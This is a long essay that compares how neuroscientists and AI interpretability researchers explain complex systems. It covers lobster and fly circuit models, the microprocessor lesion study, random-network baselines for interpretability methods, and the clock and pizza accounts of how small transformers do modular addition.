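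These successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them. Six of the seven synapses took every strength the researchers had tried, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real animals. Two circuits with nearly identical rhythms could differ at least threefold in several of these strengths. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce completely different rhythms if their cells differed.

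The same behaviour can therefore come from different mechanisms. A biologist who knew only that a circuit produced a normal pyloric rhythm would still have 452,516 candidates, even with the search limited to three cells and a coarse set of strengths.

Prinz and colleagues knew every number in their simulated three-cell circuits because they had chosen them. This made some rhythms easy to explain. In certain circuits, PY fired before LP because a strong, slow synapse held LP back while a faster one released PY sooner. But for many other circuits, they found no obvious explanation of the rhythm in the properties of the cells and synapses.

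Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real circuits vary as widely as these models do, and whether a database of simulations can settle the matter. The objection is fair, because the study shows which circuits would work, not which ones lobsters have. However, Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same neuron differed severalfold between animals. Later models also support the idea that different circuits can produce similar rhythms. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, 7 of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range among circuits with very similar pyloric rhythms. Where the variation occurs also matters, since rhythms are more sensitive to changes in intrinsic conductances than in synaptic ones (*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than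 intrinsic conductances*).

A full list of one lobster's settings would be wrong for another lobster. Prinz and colleagues think the rhythm depends on how the values combine, so a change in one can make up for a change in another. A rule for which combinations work would cover every circuit and might be far shorter than 452,516 separate lists, but nobody could find it by measuring a single animal more precisely.

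### Predicting a fly from its wiring

The full map of the adult fruit fly's brain, which the FlyWire consortium published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has in its whole body. Models built from the worm's map failed, but two 2024 models built from the fly's map made many correct predictions, even though both maps have the same kinds of gaps.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of the neurons with about 50 million synaptic connections. Each simulated neuron has a voltage v that changes according to

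dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

where v_rest is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons. Without input, v drifts back to rest. Whenever a connected neuron fires, g jumps up or down by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, and then fades within a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and starts again from rest. The researchers took the direction of each jump from a prediction of which chemical the neuron releases. Only the figure of 0.275 was theirs to adjust, and they never trained the model on behaviour.

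A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Next, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one by one, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% without these 106.

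Some of the successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would hold the proboscis back when the fly tasted weak sugar but not strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In another test, two groups of neurons from the antennae had 103 and 78 synapses with a cell that triggers grooming. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both groups to activate it. In the simulation, the second group also excited three neurons that inhibit the cell, which may explain the difference, but nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

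Most of the failures had recognisable causes. Simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting one has no effect unless another input is exciting it. The model therefore failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom, which is probably inhibitory, lifts the proboscis. Its prediction for Usnea was also wrong, and that cell type seems to work through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect similar errors wherever neuromodulators matter, and cite the worm atlas as a warning. Their successes involve two short paths, from taste to the proboscis and from the antennae to grooming, so we can learn little from them about how a fly remembers or decides.

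The second model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built it with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. They found these by training the model to detect motion in video, without using any recordings from flies.

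The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light increasing or decreasing, for all 32 cell types where experiments had established this. They also identified the known motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5. Untrained versions with the same wiring predicted the light responses well but motion detection badly. Versions trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted poorly.

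The wiring and the task did not determine a single mechanism. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 versions it also responded to upward motion, in others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preferred direction. The versions with the right direction were slightly better at the task. When Lappalainen and colleagues used the experimental finding to keep only the versions in which this cell preferred upward motion, two of its input cells had the right properties as well. As with the lobster circuits, several mechanisms fitted what the researchers knew, but here one more measurement ruled out most of the wrong ones.

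Both models are large simulations that a researcher can test by changing one neuron and running them again. The explanations that researchers drew from them, such as the grooming circuit, are shorter and involve only a few cells out of more than 100,000. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses the wiring of the whole fly brain and claims that small, independent groups of neurons best describe its activity, and that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If experiments confirm this, Hayek's objection to explaining a mind piece by piece would be weak for the fly, because people could explain one group without explaining the rest. Some researchers already try to infer function from the wiring diagram without a simulation. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted from connections alone that six cell types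 help the fly recognise shapes, and left the prediction for others to test.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Mapping a mammal's brain is a much bigger task. Jain and Lichtman point out that a cubic millimetre is far less than 1% of a mouse's brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of roughly a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The researchers had recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring and activity in one animal.

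The consortium found that neurons with similar visual preferences are more likely to connect than their positions alone would explain. This links structure to activity, but it is a statistical tendency and does not show what any particular circuit computes. The consortium also trained an artificial neural network on recordings of activity, without the wiring, and used it to predict how neurons would respond to new videos. Unlike the fly models, which start from structure and work towards activity, this mouse model predicts activity well without explaining how the structure produces it.

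### What would count as success

Jeff Lichtman has spent years mapping brains at Harvard, but he doubts that the maps will lead to understanding in the ordinary sense. Around the start of 2020 he told Nautilus that people normally understand a thing when they can hold it in their heads and explain it in words. Words come one after another, while millions of things happen in a brain at the same time. He thinks the brain will be like New York City. Information about the city is easy to get, but nobody reaches a point where they suddenly "get" it. He suggested that neuroscientists aim to describe the brain instead.

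His interviewer, Grigori Guitchounts, was finishing a doctorate on the visual parts of the rat brain. He had recorded 13 trillion numbers, enough to fill 116 billion printed pages, but wrote up the results in fewer than two dozen pages because he wanted to answer only a few questions, such as whether neurons in the visual cortex do anything when the animal can't see. Similarly, a transport planner can explain why the subway is crowded at half past eight without "getting" New York. Lichtman is probably right that no single explanation will cover a whole brain, but short explanations of particular things it does are still possible.

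Lichtman also suggested that perhaps no machine can have an output more sophisticated than itself. This is close to Hayek's conclusion, but Lichtman gave no argument for it. He said that people readily accept that a dog can't understand everything because its brain is small, but that a human brain is only a little bigger.

By 2026 he had changed the goal. Jain and Lichtman propose that understanding a circuit should mean being able to simulate its activity, predict the effect of silencing a neuron or cutting a connection, and generate artificial connectomes that look like real ones. These are good tests for neuroscience, since researchers can score them and can't yet pass them for a whole brain, but they are a poor definition of understanding. Anyone with a language model's weights can simulate it perfectly and find the effect of any change by running it again. By the first two tests, people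 already understand language models completely, although they can't explain them.

In a 2018 blog post, *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni distinguishes what a community knows from what any of its members can hold in mind. He supposes that neuroscientists now know 0.1% of everything there is to know about the brain. They would learn the rest in 200 years if their knowledge grew by only about 3.5% a year, which he finds quite believable. But he is almost certain that no individual would then feel that they understood the brain, because nobody could take in all that knowledge. Researchers might go on investigating questions that the community had already answered.

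Yarkoni's main example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people rest and let their minds wander. Many researchers want to know its core function. Yarkoni thinks it may not have one, and that "default mode network" may be only a convenient name for the combined result of many smaller processes. If so, researchers would be looking for a single principle because of the limits of the human mind, not because of anything in the brain.

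He illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which a superintelligent neural network tries to explain itself to a neuroscientist, who keeps asking for the core principle. The network replies that it has none, only many constraints that affect one another. To follow them, he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information at once in his global workspace, one theory's name for the part of the mind that shares information with the rest. The network offers him a poor approximation, but to understand even that he would need half an hour of background facts and then six or seven years of lessons in a special kind of mathematics. The story shows what it might be like to question a system that has no short explanation, though it isn't evidence that such minds exist.

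Whether a community's knowledge counts as understanding depends on what the community can do with it. The engineers who build an airliner can rely on one another's work because they designed the parts to fit together in known ways. The fly's brain evolved, so neuroscientists have to discover how its parts interact. If it divides into small, nearly independent groups, they could divide the work and combine their results. More specialists would help much less if every part depends on every other, because each specialist would need to know what all the others know.

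There may also be limits on the data neuroscientists can collect. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries supposes that fully explaining human behaviour would require recording a large share of the brain's neurons while stimulating another large share. Doing this with light alone would probably be impossible. Tissue scatters light, which would blur the signals, and enough light to overcome this would heat the brain and change its activity. Lenses that reached deep enough would destroy many of the neurons. Humphries adds that neuroscientists may be able to repair brains by predicting their activity well, even if nobody ever fully understands them.

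### Where artificial networks are easier

Researchers who study language models face some of the same problems. A model's weights stay the same while its behaviour changes with the text it is given, somewhat as one ganglion produces different rhythms in different chemical conditions. A good answer doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it, since different mechanisms could produce the same words. As the three-cell circuits showed, a researcher may know every number in a system and still not understand why it behaves as it does.

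Almost all the data missing for the worm is available for an artificial neural network. Each weight is an exact number with a sign, so researchers know whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Units affect one another only through the operations in the program, with no surrounding fluid to carry other signals. Researchers can record every activation for as long as they like without heating or damaging anything.

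Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a language model exactly. In the worms, the same stimulus sometimes produced a response and sometimes did not, and the response could change from excitation to inhibition. A worm's earlier experiences and chemical state may have affected the result, and no two worms are quite alike. A language model run twice on the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Researchers can then change one activation, run the model again and attribute every difference to that change. Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to test two thirds of the pairs of neurons in a worm's head at least once. For a neural network of that size, a laptop could test every pair in moments, and then every group of three. All this requires access to the weights, which many developers keep secret.

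Brains are easier to study than language models in some ways. Every worm has the same named neurons, so biologists can combine results from different animals, while developers keep replacing their models with new ones. Biologists also know roughly what a neuron is for if it starts in a taste organ or ends at a muscle, but the units in the middle of a language model come with no such clues. The fly's sparse wiring seems to help too. When Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict the activity of small artificial networks from a map of their connections alone, the typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 for networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 for those with 80%. Size also matters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 56,000 times the number of synaptic connections in Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly.

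The methods that neuroscientists use on brains are an obvious place to start when analysing all the data that an artificial network provides. But they gave disappointing results when researchers tried them on a computer chip that engineers fully understood.

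## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording analysed the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording already knew how it worked, so they could check whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to the right explanation.

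Jonas and Kording had better data than neuroscientists have for any brain. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A simulation based on this wiring diagram was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. They could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up.

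### What a correct explanation looks like

Engineers explain the 6502 in levels. At the top level, the chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds them and puts the result in a register, a small store inside the chip. The next instruction might copy that result to memory.

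The arithmetic unit contains a row of one-bit adders, which work like the columns of a sum on paper. Each adds two binary digits and the carry from the previous column. If all three are 1, the total is three, or 11 in binary, so the adder writes 1 and carries 1. Each adder consists of logic gates, which are made of a few transistors each. One example is the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

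An engineer who knows that a block adds numbers can ignore its transistors while studying the rest of the chip. The explanation of the whole chip is much shorter than a list of its 3,510 transistors and their connections, because the designers reused a few kinds of gate. The same explanation also applies to programs that nobody has written yet.

### What the analyses found

Jonas and Kording first analysed the chip's wiring. In an earlier study, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their positions and connections, and had tried it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. One of the types it found consists of transistors that hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, and another controls when the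 registers send or receive data. An engineer would recognise these groups, but the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups don't show that the chip reads instructions or adds numbers.

Next came lesions, which damage one part of a system to see what stops working. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in turn in the "on" position and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Jamming any of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

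The designers can't have made any of those 186 transistors for Donkey Kong, because the 6502 came out in 1975, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, and the game in 1981. But a lesion can show that a game depends on a transistor without showing what the transistor does, so someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from the seventh column of a sum to the eighth, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first picture. Jamming the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, even though it would do the same job in a tax program and Pitfall might need it a minute later.

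Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, a neuron's tendency to fire more for some stimuli than for others. They counted how often each transistor switched on just before the chip drew a pixel in Space Invaders, and compared this with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the chip's activity and the look of the screen both changed with the stage of the game.

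Several other results closely resembled recordings from brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, almost no pair switched on together more often than expected by chance, but the group was far from independent. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and have taken it as a clue to how neurons interact. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, as a brain scanner or a large electrode does with neurons, and found different rhythms in different regions. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and were of little use for understanding how information moves through the chip.

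They used these regional averages to test for Granger causality, which means that past values of one signal help predict another. The test correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. For Donkey Kong, it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

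Finally, they tried dimension reduction, which describes the activity of many units as mixtures of a few underlying patterns. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A brain researcher would probably be pleased with these matches, but they show that the chip has a clock and uses memory, and reveal little about how it computes.

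Some of the results were true and others were false, and Jonas and Kording could tell which only because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the results revealed the instruction cycle or the adder. One reason is that running a whole game uses most of the chip at once. If the researchers had made the chip repeat the same addition, they would have learned more from the lesions. They also point out that someone who already suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for one. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they currently use, which implies that the obstacle is the method rather than the human mind.

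### Is a chip a fair test?

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the 6502, while the brain evolved over millions of years. Unlike a brain, whose connections change whenever it learns, the chip runs any program without changing its wiring. This is a serious problem for the lesion experiment in particular, because most of what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is in the game's program, and Jonas and Kording damaged only the hardware.

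Sejnowski also mentioned that brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. These make brain lesions harder to interpret, because a part may be important even if nothing happens when it fails. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, therefore took a small network trained to play an arcade game and damaged its parts both one at a time and in many combinations.

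A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, suggests why the methods of neuroscience might work better on brains than on a microprocessor. Engineers keep the levels of a computer separate so that a chip designer doesn't need to know about video games. As a result, there is no reason for a transistor's activity to match anything on the screen. In a brain or a trained network, learning adjusts the parts based on how well the whole system performs, so individual parts often come to track things in the outside world. Neuroscientists have found a brain area that responds to faces and single neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and they can erase particular memories in animals. Researchers have had similar successes with language models.

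These findings are real, and the chip experiment doesn't refute them. But a part whose activity tracks something may not matter to how the system performs. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) cites several studies in which the tuning of single units had much less to do with a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Lindsay proposes testing the tools on trained networks instead of chips. Nobody knows in advance how such a network works, so researchers can't steer an analysis towards the answer they expect. They can also check any explanation by testing its predictions in new experiments.

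In *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, Pisokas (2021) took up Jonas and Kording's challenge and produced something like an engineer's explanation of one small circuit, the neurons that track which way a fruit fly is facing. A patch of activity moves through these neurons as the fly turns, even in the dark. Pisokas sorted fewer than a hundred neurons into four classes, drew a graph of their connections and merged the duplicates. The resulting graph was a ring with eight identical segments. Active neurons excite their neighbours in the ring, while inhibitory neurons suppress activity elsewhere, so only one patch stays active. In simulations, one class of neuron was needed to keep the patch steady only when the fly had no landmark to look at.

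Pisokas had two advantages that Jonas and Kording had denied themselves: he knew what to look for, because theorists had proposed rings of this kind decades earlier, and the wiring is unusually regular. He doesn't claim that the procedure would work on less regular circuits. The Stanford commentary *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole divides into levels and modules as the chip does.

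### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity matched the task. The researchers had tested a very large number of spots, some of which will always match by chance, and had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. A network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything, is the equivalent of the salmon. Researchers have still obtained plausible explanations of such networks with most of the popular methods, including those that highlight the important parts of an image and those that search for the mechanism behind a behaviour.

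One of the paper's own experiments uses probes, which are simple programs that learn to read some property, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, classified reviews much more accurately than guessing would. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the random copies. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the probe itself can learn which activations go with favourable reviews. The information is in the activations, but the experiment gives no evidence that BERT's training put it there.

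The proposed remedy is to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. In the simplest version, researchers apply the same method to B networks with random weights and count how many, k, score at least as well as the trained one. The chance of a result this good if training made no difference is then at most about

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if four or fewer of them match the trained network. Some findings pass this test. For example, the researchers tested whether the activations of Pythia, a small language model, reveal where places are on the map. Much of this information was already in the model's initial word vectors, but the last layers contained clearly more of it than random layers did.

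Other alternatives include a half-trained copy, which can show when an ability appeared, and a copy with one randomised block, which can show whether that block matters. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics. It compares each network with untrained ones and with networks trained on different equations. The second comparison helps separate what a network learned about its own equation from what any trained network would contain.

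Some newer methods do well on such tests and others don't. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains how a network recognises birds and aircraft from their parts. When the researchers randomised the network's stored examples of each class, the new explanations did not correlate with the old ones, which is the desired result. But in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's explanations of an image classifier hardly changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's last three layers. Passing is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can pass and still give people no useful information.

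Comparison with random networks can't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If researchers silence either part, the output is still correct, so the other part seems to be the whole mechanism. The two explanations are equally simple and fit equally well. Researchers can rule out both by forcing each part to 1 in turn when the input is 0. When they force A to 1, the output becomes 1, which wouldn't happen if B were the whole mechanism. The same test on B shows that A isn't the whole mechanism either.

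In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the rival explanations. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that still fit the data, instead of only the one their method happened to produce.

### Explaining the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording would explain a trained network by the recipe that produced it, rather than weight by weight. The recipe consists of an architecture (the layout of the units), an objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and a learning rule (how to change the weights after each error). Students can learn all three. Nobody could take in all the training data, but people know where it came from. For the brain, the equivalent question is how it "learns to work". *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) later developed this approach. One of its questions is which objective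 would lead a network to respond like a particular brain region.

The recipe does let people predict what a network will learn. Many image-recognition networks apply the same weights to every part of a picture, so an engineer can expect such a network to recognise a cat in the left corner even if the cats in its training pictures were mostly on the right. If the training pictures include no balloons, the network won't learn what balloons look like. Someone who knows the recipe can also change it to build a network for another task. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

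But the recipe doesn't show which label the network will give to a blurred photograph, which units it uses to do so, or what would happen if one of them failed. Nor does it show whether the network recognises cows by their shape or by the grass they usually stand on, since either method could score well in training. Two networks from the same recipe can work differently, as Lappalainen and colleagues' models of the fly's visual system did. The recipe is what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, whereas the engineers' account of the 6502 describes how the finished chip works and can be followed without knowing how the chip was designed.

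Lindsay thinks we can reasonably expect some description of a trained network that is shorter than a list of its weights and activations, though she doesn't promise that people will find it satisfying. If long effort with the tools of neuroscience fails to produce simple explanations of artificial networks, she thinks neuroscientists should consider that when deciding what to expect from the brain.

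## A small neural network explained completely

At least one trained network has the kind of short description that Lindsay hopes for. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it does so. The network has about 227,000 weights, and nobody had built a method of addition into it. This work is an example of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions.

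Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. People add modulo 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten o'clock ends at one. The network accepts numbers from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained it on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number reached the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50.

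### Numbers as positions on a wheel

The network's first step replaces each number a with the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and each increase of 1 in a moves the point by k/113 of a full turn. As a runs from 0 to 112, both coordinates rise and fall in waves with frequency k. The trained network relies on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees on the circle and 80 is at 328.1 degrees.

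The attention and feed-forward steps then combine the two points. According to Nanda and colleagues, they do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This adds the angles. At frequency 14, the total is 398.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17. Finding the remainder needs no separate step, because a number that passes 113 comes round to the start of the wheel again.

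In the last step, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, and w × 113 is 2πk, a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. The table compares this score with the scores of two wrong answers. It weights the frequencies equally, although the real network weights some more than others.

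| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows why one frequency is not enough. Eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so 25 lands at almost the same point as 17. The other frequencies separate the two.

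### Removing parts and keeping parts

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the weights and activations. Such a pattern is only a clue, since the transistors in the microprocessor that seemed tuned to brightness had no direct role in setting it. The researchers therefore changed the network and measured its loss, a number that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

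They also replaced 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons with short formulas, each made of waves at a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. In another test, they blocked the ten signals that the last step is supposed to use, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

The network's scores for every pair of inputs and every candidate answer fill a table of 1,442,897 entries. The cosine formula has five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, and accounts for 95% of the variation in that table. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell, so the remaining 5% isn't needed for the right answers.

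This proves that a learned system can be opaque at first and later be explained on a single page. Before the analysis, anyone could have read all 227,000 weights without learning how the network adds. Someone who knows the explanation can say why 17 beats 25 and what will go wrong if a frequency is missing.

### The method formed before the test results improved

Early in training, the network got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

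Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in saved copies of the half-trained network. For the first 1,400 passes, removing these frequencies did not affect performance on the training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them harmed performance more and more, although results on new sums had not yet improved. The general method was growing alongside the memorised answers. Performance on new sums jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers disappeared.

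The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that pulls every weight slightly towards zero throughout training. The wave method works with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never made the jump. Queloz and Beckmann argued that training for accuracy alone doesn't reward a network for finding compact principles; in this case, weight decay supplied that reward.

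*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) puts the beginnings of the method even earlier. It studies simpler networks, including some that learned from so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers measured how the waves in these networks line up, then built idealised networks with the same alignment, which got 95.8% right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But they supplied the clean waves themselves, so the result shows that the alignment was present, not that the original networks could use it.

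Researchers know less about why training produces waves at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and that the frequency that is strongest and best aligned at the start grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the outset, and so presupposes that waves matter for the task. For modular addition, the finished weights have been easier to explain than the training, though Lillicrap and Kording expected the reverse for neural networks.

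Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted during training when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive such measures of progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks seemed to add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the method that Nanda and colleagues had described the clock, and found a second one that they called the pizza. A pizza network also places numbers on a wheel, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines mark out slices, and the slice that contains the midpoint gives the answer. The score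 for a candidate c at one frequency is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first falls to zero if the two numbers are on opposite sides of the wheel. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one wheel usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its wheels, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

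The pizza method appeared in a network whose attention step always gave both numbers equal weight, and the clock method in one with ordinary attention. Changing the strength of attention or the width of the network could change which method appeared, and some networks contained several imperfect versions of the pizza method at once. As with the lobster's stomach rhythm, different mechanisms produced the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone did not reveal which one was responsible.

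Later work has made the difference look smaller. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula accounts for 98% of the variation in a supposed pizza network's final scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons in that network also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps where the midpoint is close to the centre.

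Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They trained hundreds of networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer of neurons, the supposed clock network had the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about how the middle of the network combines the two numbers, but this doesn't affect their findings about the five frequencies or the tests that removed them.

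The argument isn't quite settled. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks with several different learning rules, and Zhong and colleagues' test clearly classified all of them as using the clock method. However, that test checks only whether the final scores depend on the difference between the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the arrangement of points in the first layer, so both results can be correct.

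The clock and the pizza can also count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail the description includes. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat them as two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to that theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. If the remainders for 7 and 13 are 3 and 10, for example, the remainder for 91 must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of near-ties, such as 9, 17 and 25 at frequency 14, and only the right answer is in every frequency's group. Such procedures may not be limited to one kind of network, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*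 (2026) found waves and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images.

McCracken and colleagues also predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments agree. By that rule, adding modulo a million would take about three times as many frequencies as adding modulo 113. The explanation would hardly get longer, even though the network would be much larger. If networks in general behaved like this, Hayek's limit would not matter much in practice, but modular addition is an unusually regular task.

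### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

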